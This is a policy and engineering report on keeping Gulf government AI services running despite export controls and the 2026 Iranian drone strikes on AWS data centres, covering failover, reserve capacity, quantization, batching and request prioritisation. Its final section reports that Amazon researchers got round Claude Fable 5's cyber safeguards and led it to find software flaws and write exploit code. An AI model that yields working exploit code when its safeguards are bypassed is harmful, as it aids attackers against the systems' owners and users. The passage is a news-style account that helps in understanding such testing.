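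A Gulf operator could begin migrating its inference before a crisis by running 5 per cent of its chatbot's traffic on AMD chips and updating both systems whenever the model changes. Its engineers would stay in practice, and it would know the real value of e before placing a large order. If Nvidia chips then ran short, the operator could add AMD servers as soon as AMD had chips to sell and the operator had any export licence it needed.

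## Spreading computing across sites and countries

A ministry that runs its chatbot on both Nvidia and AMD servers will still lose the service if they are all in one building that burns down. Keeping capacity in several places guards against this. Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain severely tested this approach in March 2026.

A second location can also help with export rules, because the terms for accelerators differ by country. But the places safest from drones are often those where the US government has the most control.

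### Where the second site could be

A data centre's host country can claim authority over it because it is on that country's territory, and the operator's home country can do so because it has authority over its own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of them, but these accounted for 48 per cent of total investment. The true share could be higher, because projects with no identifiable operator made up another 36 per cent.

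The table compares the options for an operator in Abu Dhabi. The last column gives the shortest possible round-trip time for a signal travelling in a straight line at 200 kilometres per millisecond. Real cables take longer routes.

| Second site | Export rule for new accelerators | Who has authority | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own site elsewhere in the UAE | Same as for the first site | The UAE | 2 ms |
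| Own site in Saudi Arabia | Licence | Saudi Arabia and the UAE | 8 ms |
| Rented American cloud in Europe | None for the customer | The host country and the United States | About 50 ms |
| Gulf-owned site in France | No licence | France, the EU and the operator's home country | 52 ms |
| Gulf-owned site in Texas | No export takes place | The United States | 130 ms |

The simplest option is a second site in the UAE. The owner can normally move servers between its own sites without a new licence because neither the user nor the use changes, although an existing licence may restrict the servers to a specific address. But if the United States stopped deliveries to the UAE, neither site could expand.

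A Saudi company can equip a data centre near Paris more easily than one in Riyadh, because ordinary buyers in France need no licence. It would still need a licence to send the servers on to Riyadh later.

Gulf investors already own computing capacity abroad. Just Security reports that the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX has increased its commitment to a data centre in Paris, and that Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund invests heavily in foreign data infrastructure. But the Paris site's main customer is the French AI company Mistral, so Emirati ministries could use the site in an emergency only if MGX had reserved part of it for them.

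Distance hardly matters for a chatbot. If a model takes 50 milliseconds to produce each token, an answer of 200 tokens takes 10 seconds, and serving it from Texas adds about 1 per cent. Distance matters more for a database that waits for a server in Texas to confirm each entry, because ten entries in a row would add at least 1.3 seconds.

Data-residency rules, which require certain data to stay in the country, can be a bigger obstacle. After the March strikes, the UAE's central bank temporarily allowed banks to run some cloud functions from data centres abroad, according to Start Magazine's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities*. A bank that needs such permission should seek it before a crisis. Encryption lets a bank store copies in France and keep the keys at home, but a customer's data generally has to be decrypted before a model in France can answer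 questions about it.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another under a treaty that protects them much like diplomatic premises. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 and keeps copies of important state records in a data centre there. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the protected area or seize the servers without Estonia's consent.

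Gulf states have mostly tried to attract other countries' data. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers keep data there under their own country's law. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would offer foreign governments and companies similar arrangements. A Gulf government that wanted a protected backup abroad would instead need a treaty with the host country. There is no clear evidence that any of them has one in force.

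A treaty of this kind would protect an Emirati backup in Paris from French courts and police. It would not exempt the accelerators from the US Export Administration Regulations, and if an American company ran the servers, the US government could still give that company orders. Legal protection also does not prevent drone attacks, so foreign customers who chose Bahrain for its law were as exposed to them as everyone else.

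### How failover works

Failover means moving a service to a reserve site when the main one fails. For a government chatbot with its main site in Abu Dhabi and a reserve in France, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Copy the data continuously.** The system can save each record at both sites before confirming it, which loses nothing but makes every entry wait for France. Or it can confirm at once and send the copy later. If it sends copies every 15 minutes, a sudden failure can lose the last 15 minutes of records.
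2. **Install the model in advance.** The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers take up 140 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit connection could carry them in about two minutes, but not after the main site has gone. The operator can copy an open-weight model itself. With a closed model, it depends on the provider offering the same model at the reserve location.
3. **Reserve the accelerators.** The contract should guarantee a number of chips and how quickly the operator can have them.
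4. **Redirect the users.** A monitoring program outside both sites sends test questions every few seconds. After several failures in a row, it changes the internet address record that leads users' apps to the service. Networks remember old addresses for a while, so the operator has to set that period to a minute or so beforehand.
5. **Let users back gradually.** Engineers first check the answers and switch off features that can wait.
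6. **Return to the main site.** The operator copies back all the records created in France before it moves the users again.

Engineers should rehearse this every few months by switching off the main site. They should also restore a backup onto empty machines and time it. A backup can look complete and still be useless, for example if the only copy of its encryption key was in the building that burned down.

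### How much reserve capacity two or three sites need

Suppose a service needs D chips at busy times and the operator has n equal sites. To survive the loss of any k of them, each site needs D / (n − k) chips, so the total is

n × D / (n − k)

The operator with 35,000 GB300s in the earlier example needs 24,500 of them at busy times. For that load, the formula gives:

| Sites | Losses to survive | Chips per site | Total | Extra chips |
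|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 24,500 | 49,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 12,250 | 36,750 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 24,500 | 73,500 | 200% |

At $40,000 per chip, the extra chips needed to carry the full busy-time load after losing one site would cost $980 million with two sites and $490 million with three. The operator could instead divide the 35,000 chips it already has among the sites. After losing one site, it could then carry 71 per cent of the busy-time load if it had started with two sites, or 95 per cent if it had started with three.

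Three sites are therefore much better value, as long as they fail separately. If one attack disabled two of them, the third would have 11,667 chips, enough for 48 per cent of the load. That might be enough if the operator suspended everything except licence renewals, medical appointments and other essential requests. If these made up 40 per cent of the load, they would need only 9,800 chips.

A fixed authorisation makes reserve capacity harder to build. If Humain split its 35,000 chips evenly between two sites and wanted either one to be able to carry the whole service, it could use only 17,500 for its normal peak.

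### The Iranian strikes of 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. On 1 March, drone strikes disabled two of the three zones in its UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, which describes the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

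AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that another drone had landed near a facility in Bahrain. Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that the drones damaged the buildings and power supply, and that water from firefighting made the damage worse in places.

| Date | Attack or announcement | Effect on AWS services |
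|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit two sites in the UAE and damage one in Bahrain | Two of three UAE zones offline; one Bahrain zone impaired |
| Early April | Another strike on Bahrain | A second zone disrupted; the whole Bahrain region offline |
| July | Iran says it fired cruise missiles at the Bahrain site and destroyed it | No confirmation from AWS on its status page |
| 15 September | AWS says it cannot recover some customers' data | Data held only in Bahrain, or only in one UAE zone, lost |

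Most of the companies whose recovery is publicly known restored service within days. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank restored its mobile banking after 48 hours (Khan, 2026, *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption*). The ride-hailing app Careem, the delivery app Talabat and several financial companies also returned in the first days. EnterpriseAM, a business news site that was also affected, reported that services were recovering as they moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. It had moved its own website and restored the missing data by hand from its office systems.

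The data centres took far longer. AWS warned in early March that recovery would be "prolonged", and later said that repairs would take months. In September it was still working on the two other UAE zones and promised news "in the coming months". *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Bahrain's customers will not get an update until early 2027. By then the region will have been completely offline for about nine months.

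AWS said most customers had re-established operations in other regions from backups or data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The number of customers who had not is unknown.

Many recovery plans relied on backups in other zones of the same region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that these plans failed when the strikes took down two UAE zones together. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its design could withstand. Customers were responsible for any copies kept further away.

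An AI service would probably have been harder to move. Careem and the others mainly needed ordinary servers and databases, which AWS had elsewhere. A large chatbot needs accelerators, and the head of an AWS partner company told Haranas that few people realise how scarce inference capacity is. An operator that starts looking for 9,800 accelerators on the day of an attack may not find them.

Data centres are also easy to disable from the air. Kahn (2026) explains in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that cooling units and generators often stand in the open, so an attacker can shut down a site without hitting the servers. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would protect the servers but would still have to release their heat above ground.

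### What the war did to the cost of building

Before the war, the UAE's main advantage was speed. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over 12 years of operation. It estimated that getting from project approval to the first running chips took about 22 months in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude the search for a site and the further year or so needed to reach full capacity.

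Time matters so much because a data centre of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month. In the model, a one-year delay costs an American site $543 million, more than doubling its electricity price would. The UAE's speed helped make a data centre there worth 3.5 per cent more than one in the United States.

The model then adds the war in two versions:

| | Extra delay | Rise in construction costs, excluding computers | War insurance a year, as a share of capital spending | Value compared with a US site |
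|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

The American site is worth about $10 billion, so a site in the UAE loses around $520 million in the short war and $1.1 billion in the prolonged one. If delays cost as much in the UAE as in the United States, they account for about two-thirds of the loss in the short war and half in the prolonged one, and insurance and shipping make up the rest.

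The insurance assumption looks optimistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf had risen nineteen-fold, to $5 million. If that is a yearly premium, insuring a whole data centre would cost 5 per cent of its value a year, five times the rate assumed in the model for a prolonged war. The real losses could therefore be larger than the table shows, although owners may insure only part of a site, or premiums may fall.

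The 22-month estimate is also uncertain because it draws partly on announced schedules. When GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared the two countries, nobody had yet built a data centre of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE. GovAI also did not model the time needed to connect very large sites. It found that total costs were about the same in both countries, so if the UAE loses its lead in speed, it has little else to offer a purely commercial investor.

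Some private investors have reacted as the model would predict. The chief executive of Pure Data Centre Group told CNBC that the company had paused investment decisions in the Middle East, according to The Next Web. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, where it was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. State-backed Emirati companies have kept building, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. They can accept a lower return because Abu Dhabi wants computing power on its own soil.

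AWS also still planned to open its first Saudi cloud region in December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). This could give customers in the UAE a nearby backup in another country, though Saudi Arabia is also within Iran's reach.

### When the two kinds of protection conflict

War and export restrictions threaten different sites. The table assumes the operator already has a working copy of its service at the second site.

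| Event | Second site in the UAE | Rented American cloud in Europe | Gulf-owned site in France, with a European operator | Gulf-owned site in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran attacks the UAE | May fail too | Keeps running | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| The United States stops chip deliveries to the UAE | Keeps running but cannot grow | Can grow | Can grow, unless the halt also covers Emirati owners | Can grow |
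| The United States bars American companies from serving Emirati customers | Keeps running if a local company operates it | Stops | Keeps running, perhaps without American support | Stops |
| Undersea cables to Europe fail | Keeps running | Users may lose access | Users may lose access | Users may lose access |

The last of these events is more likely than it sounds. Seventeen cables pass through the Red Sea, and by March 2026 the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz were both conflict zones, according to Kahn.

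France does well in the table because it is outside Iran's usual range of targets and an operator there does not have to be American. But a new site there would take years to build, and renting from a European company may cost more than renting from Amazon. A ministry could limit the expense by keeping its full service in the UAE and only enough capacity in France for essential requests. It would also need approval to hold residents' data there.

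American operators are the best protection against slow deliveries, but Iran has made them targets. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, and they also threatened Microsoft, Google and Apple the day before the April strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. An Emirati company's servers would not necessarily be safer, since the Guards have also threatened the Stargate UAE campus, which the Emirati company G42 funds.

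Export rules also affect how quickly an operator can rebuild. Amazon is on the UAE's approved list and can replace destroyed accelerators there without a licence. In Bahrain it would probably need one, because BIS might well treat a new hall of servers as a new export rather than a one-for-one repair.

An operator that fears attack has reason to spread its chips across many small sites and say little about where they are. But American officials want the chips to be easy to track, as G42's planned monitoring system and the Chip Security Act show. Each extra site makes tracking more work, and the list of sites it produces would be very useful to Iran if it leaked.

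## Running the same service on fewer chips

An operator that has lost a site or is waiting for a licence can often serve more people with the chips it still has. Its engineers can shrink the model, share each chip among more users, or use the largest model only for hard questions. Most of these methods also work on chips that are several years old.

### How much memory a model needs

A model runs only if the chips can hold all of this:

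memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Each of the model's parameters, or weights, takes 2 bytes at 16 bits, 1 byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Working memory mainly holds the keys and values, which are intermediate results that the model keeps for every token in a conversation to avoid recalculating them.

Jais 2 70B is the latest large version of Abu Dhabi's Arabic model. According to *Jais 2* (2026), it has 68 layers with 56 attention heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 68 × 56 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 1.95 megabytes of memory. A conversation of 2,000 tokens therefore needs 3.9 gigabytes, and 16 such conversations need 62 gigabytes.

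The table assumes H100s with 80 gigabytes each, of which the operator leaves a tenth for the serving software.

| Precision | Weights | Working memory for 16 users | Total | H100s needed | Users at once on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 140 GB | 62 GB | 202 GB | 4 | 37 |
| 8 bits | 70 GB | 62 GB | 132 GB | 2 | 55 |
| 4 bits | 35 GB | 62 GB | 97 GB | 2 | 64 |

The 16-bit total would just fit on three H100s, but serving software usually divides the attention heads equally among the chips, and the model's 56 heads can't be split evenly three ways. One H100 can hold the 4-bit version and nine users' conversations. The 8-bit version would also fit on one H100 but leave only 2 gigabytes of memory, too little for a single conversation of this length.

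On newer chips, lower precision makes room for more users instead of reducing the number of chips needed. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold even the 16-bit version with eight users. It has room for 26 users at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits.

The model's design can matter as much as its precision. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, groups of attention heads share their keys and values, so the model needs about a sixth as much working memory per token as Jais 2.

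### Storing weights at lower precision

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. A common method handles the weights in groups of 128. At 4 bits, a weight can take one of 16 levels. If the weights in a group range from −0.30 to 0.45, the levels are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.12 becomes level 8, which stands for 0.10. The computer stores the 8 for that weight, and the lowest value and step size once for the whole group. Better methods then adjust the other weights so that the rounding errors largely cancel out on a sample of text.

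In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s that handled many requests at once. The 8-bit version answered 1.77 times as many requests as the 16-bit one, and the 4-bit version 1.55 times as many. The average score on a set of common tests was 84.4 at 16 bits, 84.2 at 8 bits and 84.0 at 4 bits. On a harder set, the 4-bit version lost about one point out of 42.

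The 4-bit version was slower than the 8-bit one because the chips were serving many users at once. A chip with one user spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so smaller weights make it much faster. With many users, each read of the weights serves all of them, and arithmetic becomes the limit. An H100 multiplies 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but it has to convert 4-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying them.

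*Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects the published speed tests for mid-sized models and finds in all of them that 4-bit weights give a smaller speedup as the number of users rises. With one user, they made Qwen2.5-14B 2.12 times as fast on an A100. With 256 users, they made Gemma 3 12B only 1.02 times as fast on an H100.

The best number format depends on which chips the operator has. A100s can calculate with 8-bit integers but not with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which lose less accuracy. H100s can use both, and the GB300s that G42 and Humain are receiving can also multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers directly, though this reduces quality more. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept about 95 per cent of its average score with 4-bit arithmetic and more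 than 99 per cent with 8-bit.

Even reducing a model to 8 bits can make it perform worse. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) compared 8-bit and full-precision versions of models on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over several steps. Llama 4 Maverick did worse at 8 bits, while Llama 3.3 70B did not.

### What quantization costs in Arabic

Most tests of quantization use English, but a few cover Arabic. Biswas, Mikros and Zaghouani (2026), in *Compression Through a Context Lens*, asked three models 500 multiple-choice questions about Saudi law, without giving them the text of the law. A 4-bit format cut the models' memory by 64 to 71 per cent, less than the 75 per cent the formula predicts, because some parts stay at higher precision. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points for the Qatari model Fanar and 1.6 points for Jais 8B, and fell by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B.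 With 500 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.8 points, so these changes may be due to chance. *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025) likewise found that 8-bit and most 4-bit versions lost less than 2 points on a general Arabic test.

Storing a language model's weights in fewer than 4 bits each degrades its Arabic far more than its English. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Reducing the weights of the small model Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits raised its perplexity 1.35-fold in English and 4.37-fold in Arabic. A correction for each language recovered about 79 per cent of the Arabic loss.

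Small models can fail even at 4 bits. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, found that 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 could no longer give valid answers in some languages with non-Latin scripts. A Gulf operator should therefore treat 4 bits as the limit and test its own model in Arabic first. Multiple-choice questions are not enough because they don't show whether a chatbot still writes good Arabic or understands Gulf dialects.

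### Smaller models and mixtures of experts

Distillation replaces a large model with a smaller one that imitates it. The large model, the teacher, answers many questions, and the small one, the student, trains on the answers. In a more thorough version, the student also learns the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next token. The operator needs permission from the teacher's owner, because some licences and terms of service forbid distillation.

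Biswas and his co-authors also tested distillation. Their teacher model, a version of Fanar adapted to Saudi law, answered 77.2 per cent of the questions correctly. A student model with 7 billion parameters reached 76.6 per cent. One with 3 billion reached 73.6 per cent and needed about 6 gigabytes for its weights instead of 16. The smallest student, with half a billion, reached only 52.8 per cent.

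A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic in a different way. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super has 120.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.8 billion per token. The chips still have to hold all the experts, since the router may pick any of them. At 4 bits, Nemotron-3-Super's weights need about 60 gigabytes, against 35 for Jais 2 70B, but the model does less than a fifth of the arithmetic per token.

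Nvidia combined the two methods in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues, 2026). It trimmed Super's experts, halved the average number that each token uses, and used distillation from the original to recover lost accuracy. The resulting model has 75.3 billion parameters and uses 9.3 billion per token. On a server with eight B200s, it produced 2.03 times as much text as Super while giving every user 100 tokens a second. The average test score fell from 71.9 to 70.7 per cent. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) describes similar work that cut OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B to 88 billion parameters, with the aim of raising output 1.6-fold on eight H100s.

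This kind of compression takes a lot of computing. Bercovich's team used up to 320 billion tokens of text for the distillation, roughly a seventh of the amount used to train Jais 2 from scratch. An operator already short of chips would have to divert them from serving users for a while. It would usually do better to download a model that someone else has compressed, or to compress its own before a shortage begins.

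### Sharing each chip among more users

Batching, or answering many users at once, brings by far the largest gain. In the tests of Gemma 3 12B that Kadvani and colleagues list, an H100 took 3.73 seconds to write 256 tokens for one user and 14.07 seconds to write 256 tokens each for 256 users together. Each user waited almost four times as long, but the chip produced 68 times as much text per second. The answers are just as good, apart from small differences in rounding.

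Serving programs such as vLLM already group requests automatically, and they start a new request as soon as another finishes instead of waiting for the whole group. An operator using one already has most of the gain from grouping, and can increase it mainly by managing memory better.

vLLM hands out working memory in small blocks as a conversation grows. But operators often set every server to accept the longest request that anyone might send. According to *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026), 80 per cent of the requests in a large set of Microsoft cloud data fit into 2,000 tokens, while operators set their servers for 64,000 or more. With Llama 3 70B, the memory that holds 16 conversations of 64,000 tokens can hold 128 of 8,000. The paper proposes separate servers for short and long requests. An operator can also store the keys and values at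 8 bits, which halves the working memory.

Organisations that run many models can waste even more. Alibaba's cloud offered hundreds, and Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, found that 94 per cent of them received only 1.35 per cent of the requests but occupied 17.7 per cent of the GPUs. Letting models take turns on the same chip helps less than one might expect if each has to finish its answer first. The average number of models busy at any moment is

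M × (1 − e^(−λT))

where M is the number of models, λ the number of requests per second for each and T the time in seconds that an answer takes. If each of 100 models gets a request every 27 seconds and needs 17 seconds to answer it, about 47 are busy at once.

Alibaba's system can switch models in the middle of an answer, which lets up to seven models share a GPU. This cut the number of GPUs needed for the models on the system from 1,192 to 213. The GPUs were H20s, according to Tom's Hardware (*Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*), and the supply of Nvidia chips in China was already tight. A Gulf government whose agencies each keep a rarely used model on their own servers could use far fewer GPUs by pooling those servers, but a single busy chatbot would gain very little from this approach.

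### Letting a small model draft the answer

A language model normally needs a full pass through its weights for every token. Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass:

1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, for example three.
2. The large model checks all of them in a single pass. If the chip has arithmetic to spare, this takes about as long as writing one token.
3. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, and supplies the next token itself.

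In theory the final text is statistically the same as if the large model had written it alone, so quality does not suffer. The time per token, compared with ordinary writing, is

(drafting time + checking time) / tokens gained

with both times measured in ordinary passes of the large model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, estimate that a suitable draft model for Llama 3 70B takes an eighth as long per pass as the large model. Three draft passes then cost 0.375. If checking costs 1 and each round yields three tokens, the result is 1.375 / 3 = 0.46, which makes the model 2.2 times as fast.

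In measurements on four H100s, a variant of speculative decoding that drafts with an extra layer instead of a separate model made Llama 3 70B 1.96 times as fast when handling one request at a time. With 32 requests at once, the speedup fell to 1.72 times. Busy chips have less spare computing capacity, so processing drafts that are then rejected takes time away from other users' requests.

Speculative decoding can slow a service down under heavier loads. *AgentSpec* (2026) found that it slowed a coding agent on Qwen3-8B when more than 32 requests ran at once. *JS²* (2026) also measured losses at high loads, starting at lower loads on a consumer graphics card than on an A100. One exception is the Llama 3.1 8B model in *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), which gained more in large batches than in small ones. An operator with too few chips should measure the effect at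 its busiest hour and switch speculative decoding off if it doesn't help.

### Sending easy requests to a small model

A resident who asks when an office opens doesn't need a model with 70 billion parameters. With routing, a small program estimates how hard each request is and chooses the model accordingly. If a share r of requests goes to a small model that costs a fraction c as much as the large one, the average cost is

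r × c + (1 − r)

If a router sends 70 per cent of requests to a small model that needs a tenth of the large model's compute, the average request needs 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37 of the large model's compute, a saving of almost two-thirds. Even if the small model needed no compute, the same chips could serve at most 3.3 times as many requests, because the other 30 per cent would still go to the large model. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that once a router picks the large model, the request uses that model's full compute.

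Published savings from routing between models vary widely. In *LLMRank* (2025), a router that chose among several models came within 1.8 per cent of GPT-4's quality at nearly a twelfth of the cost. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) compares earlier systems, including RouteLLM, which cut costs about 3.7-fold on a conversation test while keeping 95 per cent of GPT-4's score. On school mathematics, RouteLLM saved less and kept only 87 per cent.

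These studies measure the cost of running the models in dollars and don't report how many chips the operator would save. A router may also misclassify requests in dialects that were rare in its training data and send hard questions to a model that answers them badly. The operator can limit the damage by giving users a button that sends the question to the large model.

### Why the gains do not multiply

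Since several of these methods roughly double output, it is tempting to multiply the figures. Two combinations show why that goes wrong:

| Combination | Separate gains | Expected product | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights and batches of 256, Gemma 3 12B on an H100 | 1.37× and 68× | 93× | 69× |
| Compression and speculative decoding, Nemotron on eight B200s | 2.03× and 3.04× | 6.2× | 4.6× |

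In the first case, both methods reduce the time spent reading weights for each user. Batching removes nearly all of that time, so smaller weights save little more.

Speculative decoding conflicts with 4-bit weights for a similar reason. It uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the chip reads weights, and smaller weights shorten that idle time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization*, 2025) found that checking a large draft with an 8-billion-parameter Llama on an A100 took less than 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass at 16 bits, but 1.8 times as long at 4 bits. If checking took that long in the example above, the gain would shrink from 2.2 to 1.4. They still made a 4-bit Llama 3 70B run 2.78 times as fast on one A100 by adding a medium-sized model to filter the drafts first.

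A 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights needs at least two 80-gigabyte chips, which constantly have to exchange results. With 4-bit weights, it can run on one. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) notes that eliminating this exchange can save more time than the smaller weights themselves.

Tokens per second can also be misleading, because some models use more tokens to answer the same question. Nvidia's smaller Nemotron-3-Nano produced 5.84 times as much text as Super but completed only 3.87 times as many requests, because its answers were about 50% longer. It also scored 11 points lower. Operators should count finished requests of acceptable quality and test the whole combination on their own traffic.

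### Who gets served first

If demand still exceeds capacity, the operator has to decide which requests wait. If it serves them in order of arrival, a request about a medical appointment may wait behind a thousand requests to polish a letter.

*Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) describes a scheduler with several tiers, from critical to background. Each tier has its own reserve of memory. As long as a critical request is running on a busy server, the scheduler treats that server as fuller than it is and sends ordinary requests elsewhere. For a service like TAMM, the tiers could look like this:

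| Tier | Examples | What happens in a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Medical appointments, expiring licences | Full service from reserved capacity |
| Standard | Questions about fees and forms | Smaller model and shorter answers |
| Optional | Help with writing letters | A clear refusal, with a time to try again |
| Background | Summaries of old files | A pause until the queue has cleared |

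Within a tier, the length of a request matters. *Cascade* (2026) studies a server for agents that send mostly short requests and a few with tens of thousands of tokens. If the server always takes the most urgent request first, it spends its time on long requests it can hardly finish in time, while short ones miss their deadlines. The paper's scheduler therefore weighs urgency against the work each request needs.

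Refusing some requests early can serve users better than delaying them all. In tests in *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026), a policy that slightly delayed every type of longer request and rejected none hid the overload in the queue, and the number of useful answers collapsed. The paper's preferred policy rejected mainly the longest requests and never a short one. A ministry should instead rank requests by purpose first and length second, because a long medical request may matter more than a short casual one.

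Non-urgent requests can run on whatever capacity urgent ones leave free. *SageServe* (2025) keeps both kinds in one pool of GPUs and sends the non-urgent ones wherever the urgent load is low. Each agency also needs a quota for urgent requests, or it will soon mark all its requests urgent.

Prioritizing essential requests and making models more efficient save more chips together than either does alone. The operator with 35,000 GB300s needed 9,800 of them for essential requests. If it was still running its models at 16 bits, switching to 8-bit versions would reduce that to about 5,500, assuming the same 1.77-fold gain as on the H100s.

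### Can efficiency replace new chips?

Sceptics object that rivals can use all of these methods too. Most are public, and much of the software is free. If a company in Texas and one in Riyadh both double their output per chip, the Saudi company is no closer to catching up. It may fall further behind, because newer chips can calculate in number formats that older ones can only store.

Models are also using more computing for each task. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 700 tokens per answer in ordinary conversations. For difficult reasoning problems, they had to raise the limit on an answer from 8,192 tokens to 32,768 to avoid cutting models off. A reasoning answer of 7,000 tokens, ten times as long as the conversational ones, would cancel a tenfold gain in efficiency. Agents also use long contexts, which take up memory. At Jais 2's rate of 1.95 megabytes per token, an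 agent with 32,000 tokens of context would need as much working memory as the 16 ordinary users in the first table.

The objection is correct about competition and fast growth. In the model of a halted fleet, doubling output once postpones the shortage by about a year if demand doubles annually, and by about three years if demand grows by 25 per cent a year, assuming no further software gains. The model already allowed for software to raise output by 20 per cent a year, and much of that would have to come from the methods described here, so an operator can't count those gains twice. An operator that has already applied all these methods has fewer ways left to raise output when deliveries stop.

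But a government service doesn't have to compete with US companies. If residents ask roughly the same questions next year, efficiency gains let the department answer them with fewer of its existing chips, and it can reserve slow reasoning for the few cases that need it. Efficiency, especially combined with priority rules, is therefore better at maintaining existing service than at supporting growth, which it can do only for a limited time.

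Lower precision helps less with keeping a service up to date than with keeping it running. It can make a new open-weight model fit on old chips, but the operator will still pay more per answer than a rival with new chips.

Running a 4-bit model on a few local servers may spare a government from renting capacity abroad, which can help it keep to the system's original purpose. But saving chips can also undermine that purpose even though the service keeps running, for example if a ministry built its system to give residents good answers in Arabic and then switches to a small model that handles Arabic poorly.

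## Keeping access to the models themselves

An operator must have a model to shrink it or share it among more users. In June 2026, customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost access to two Anthropic models even though the accelerators that had run the models still worked.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strict safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

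Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June (1:21 am Saturday in Abu Dhabi), the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

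Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers who used them through other companies' clouds also lost access, because Anthropic was responsible for complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result of the bypass as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. It later tested eight other models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight could write the same exploit code.

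| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce Department approves access for some US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted; talks continue on access for other partners, including those abroad |
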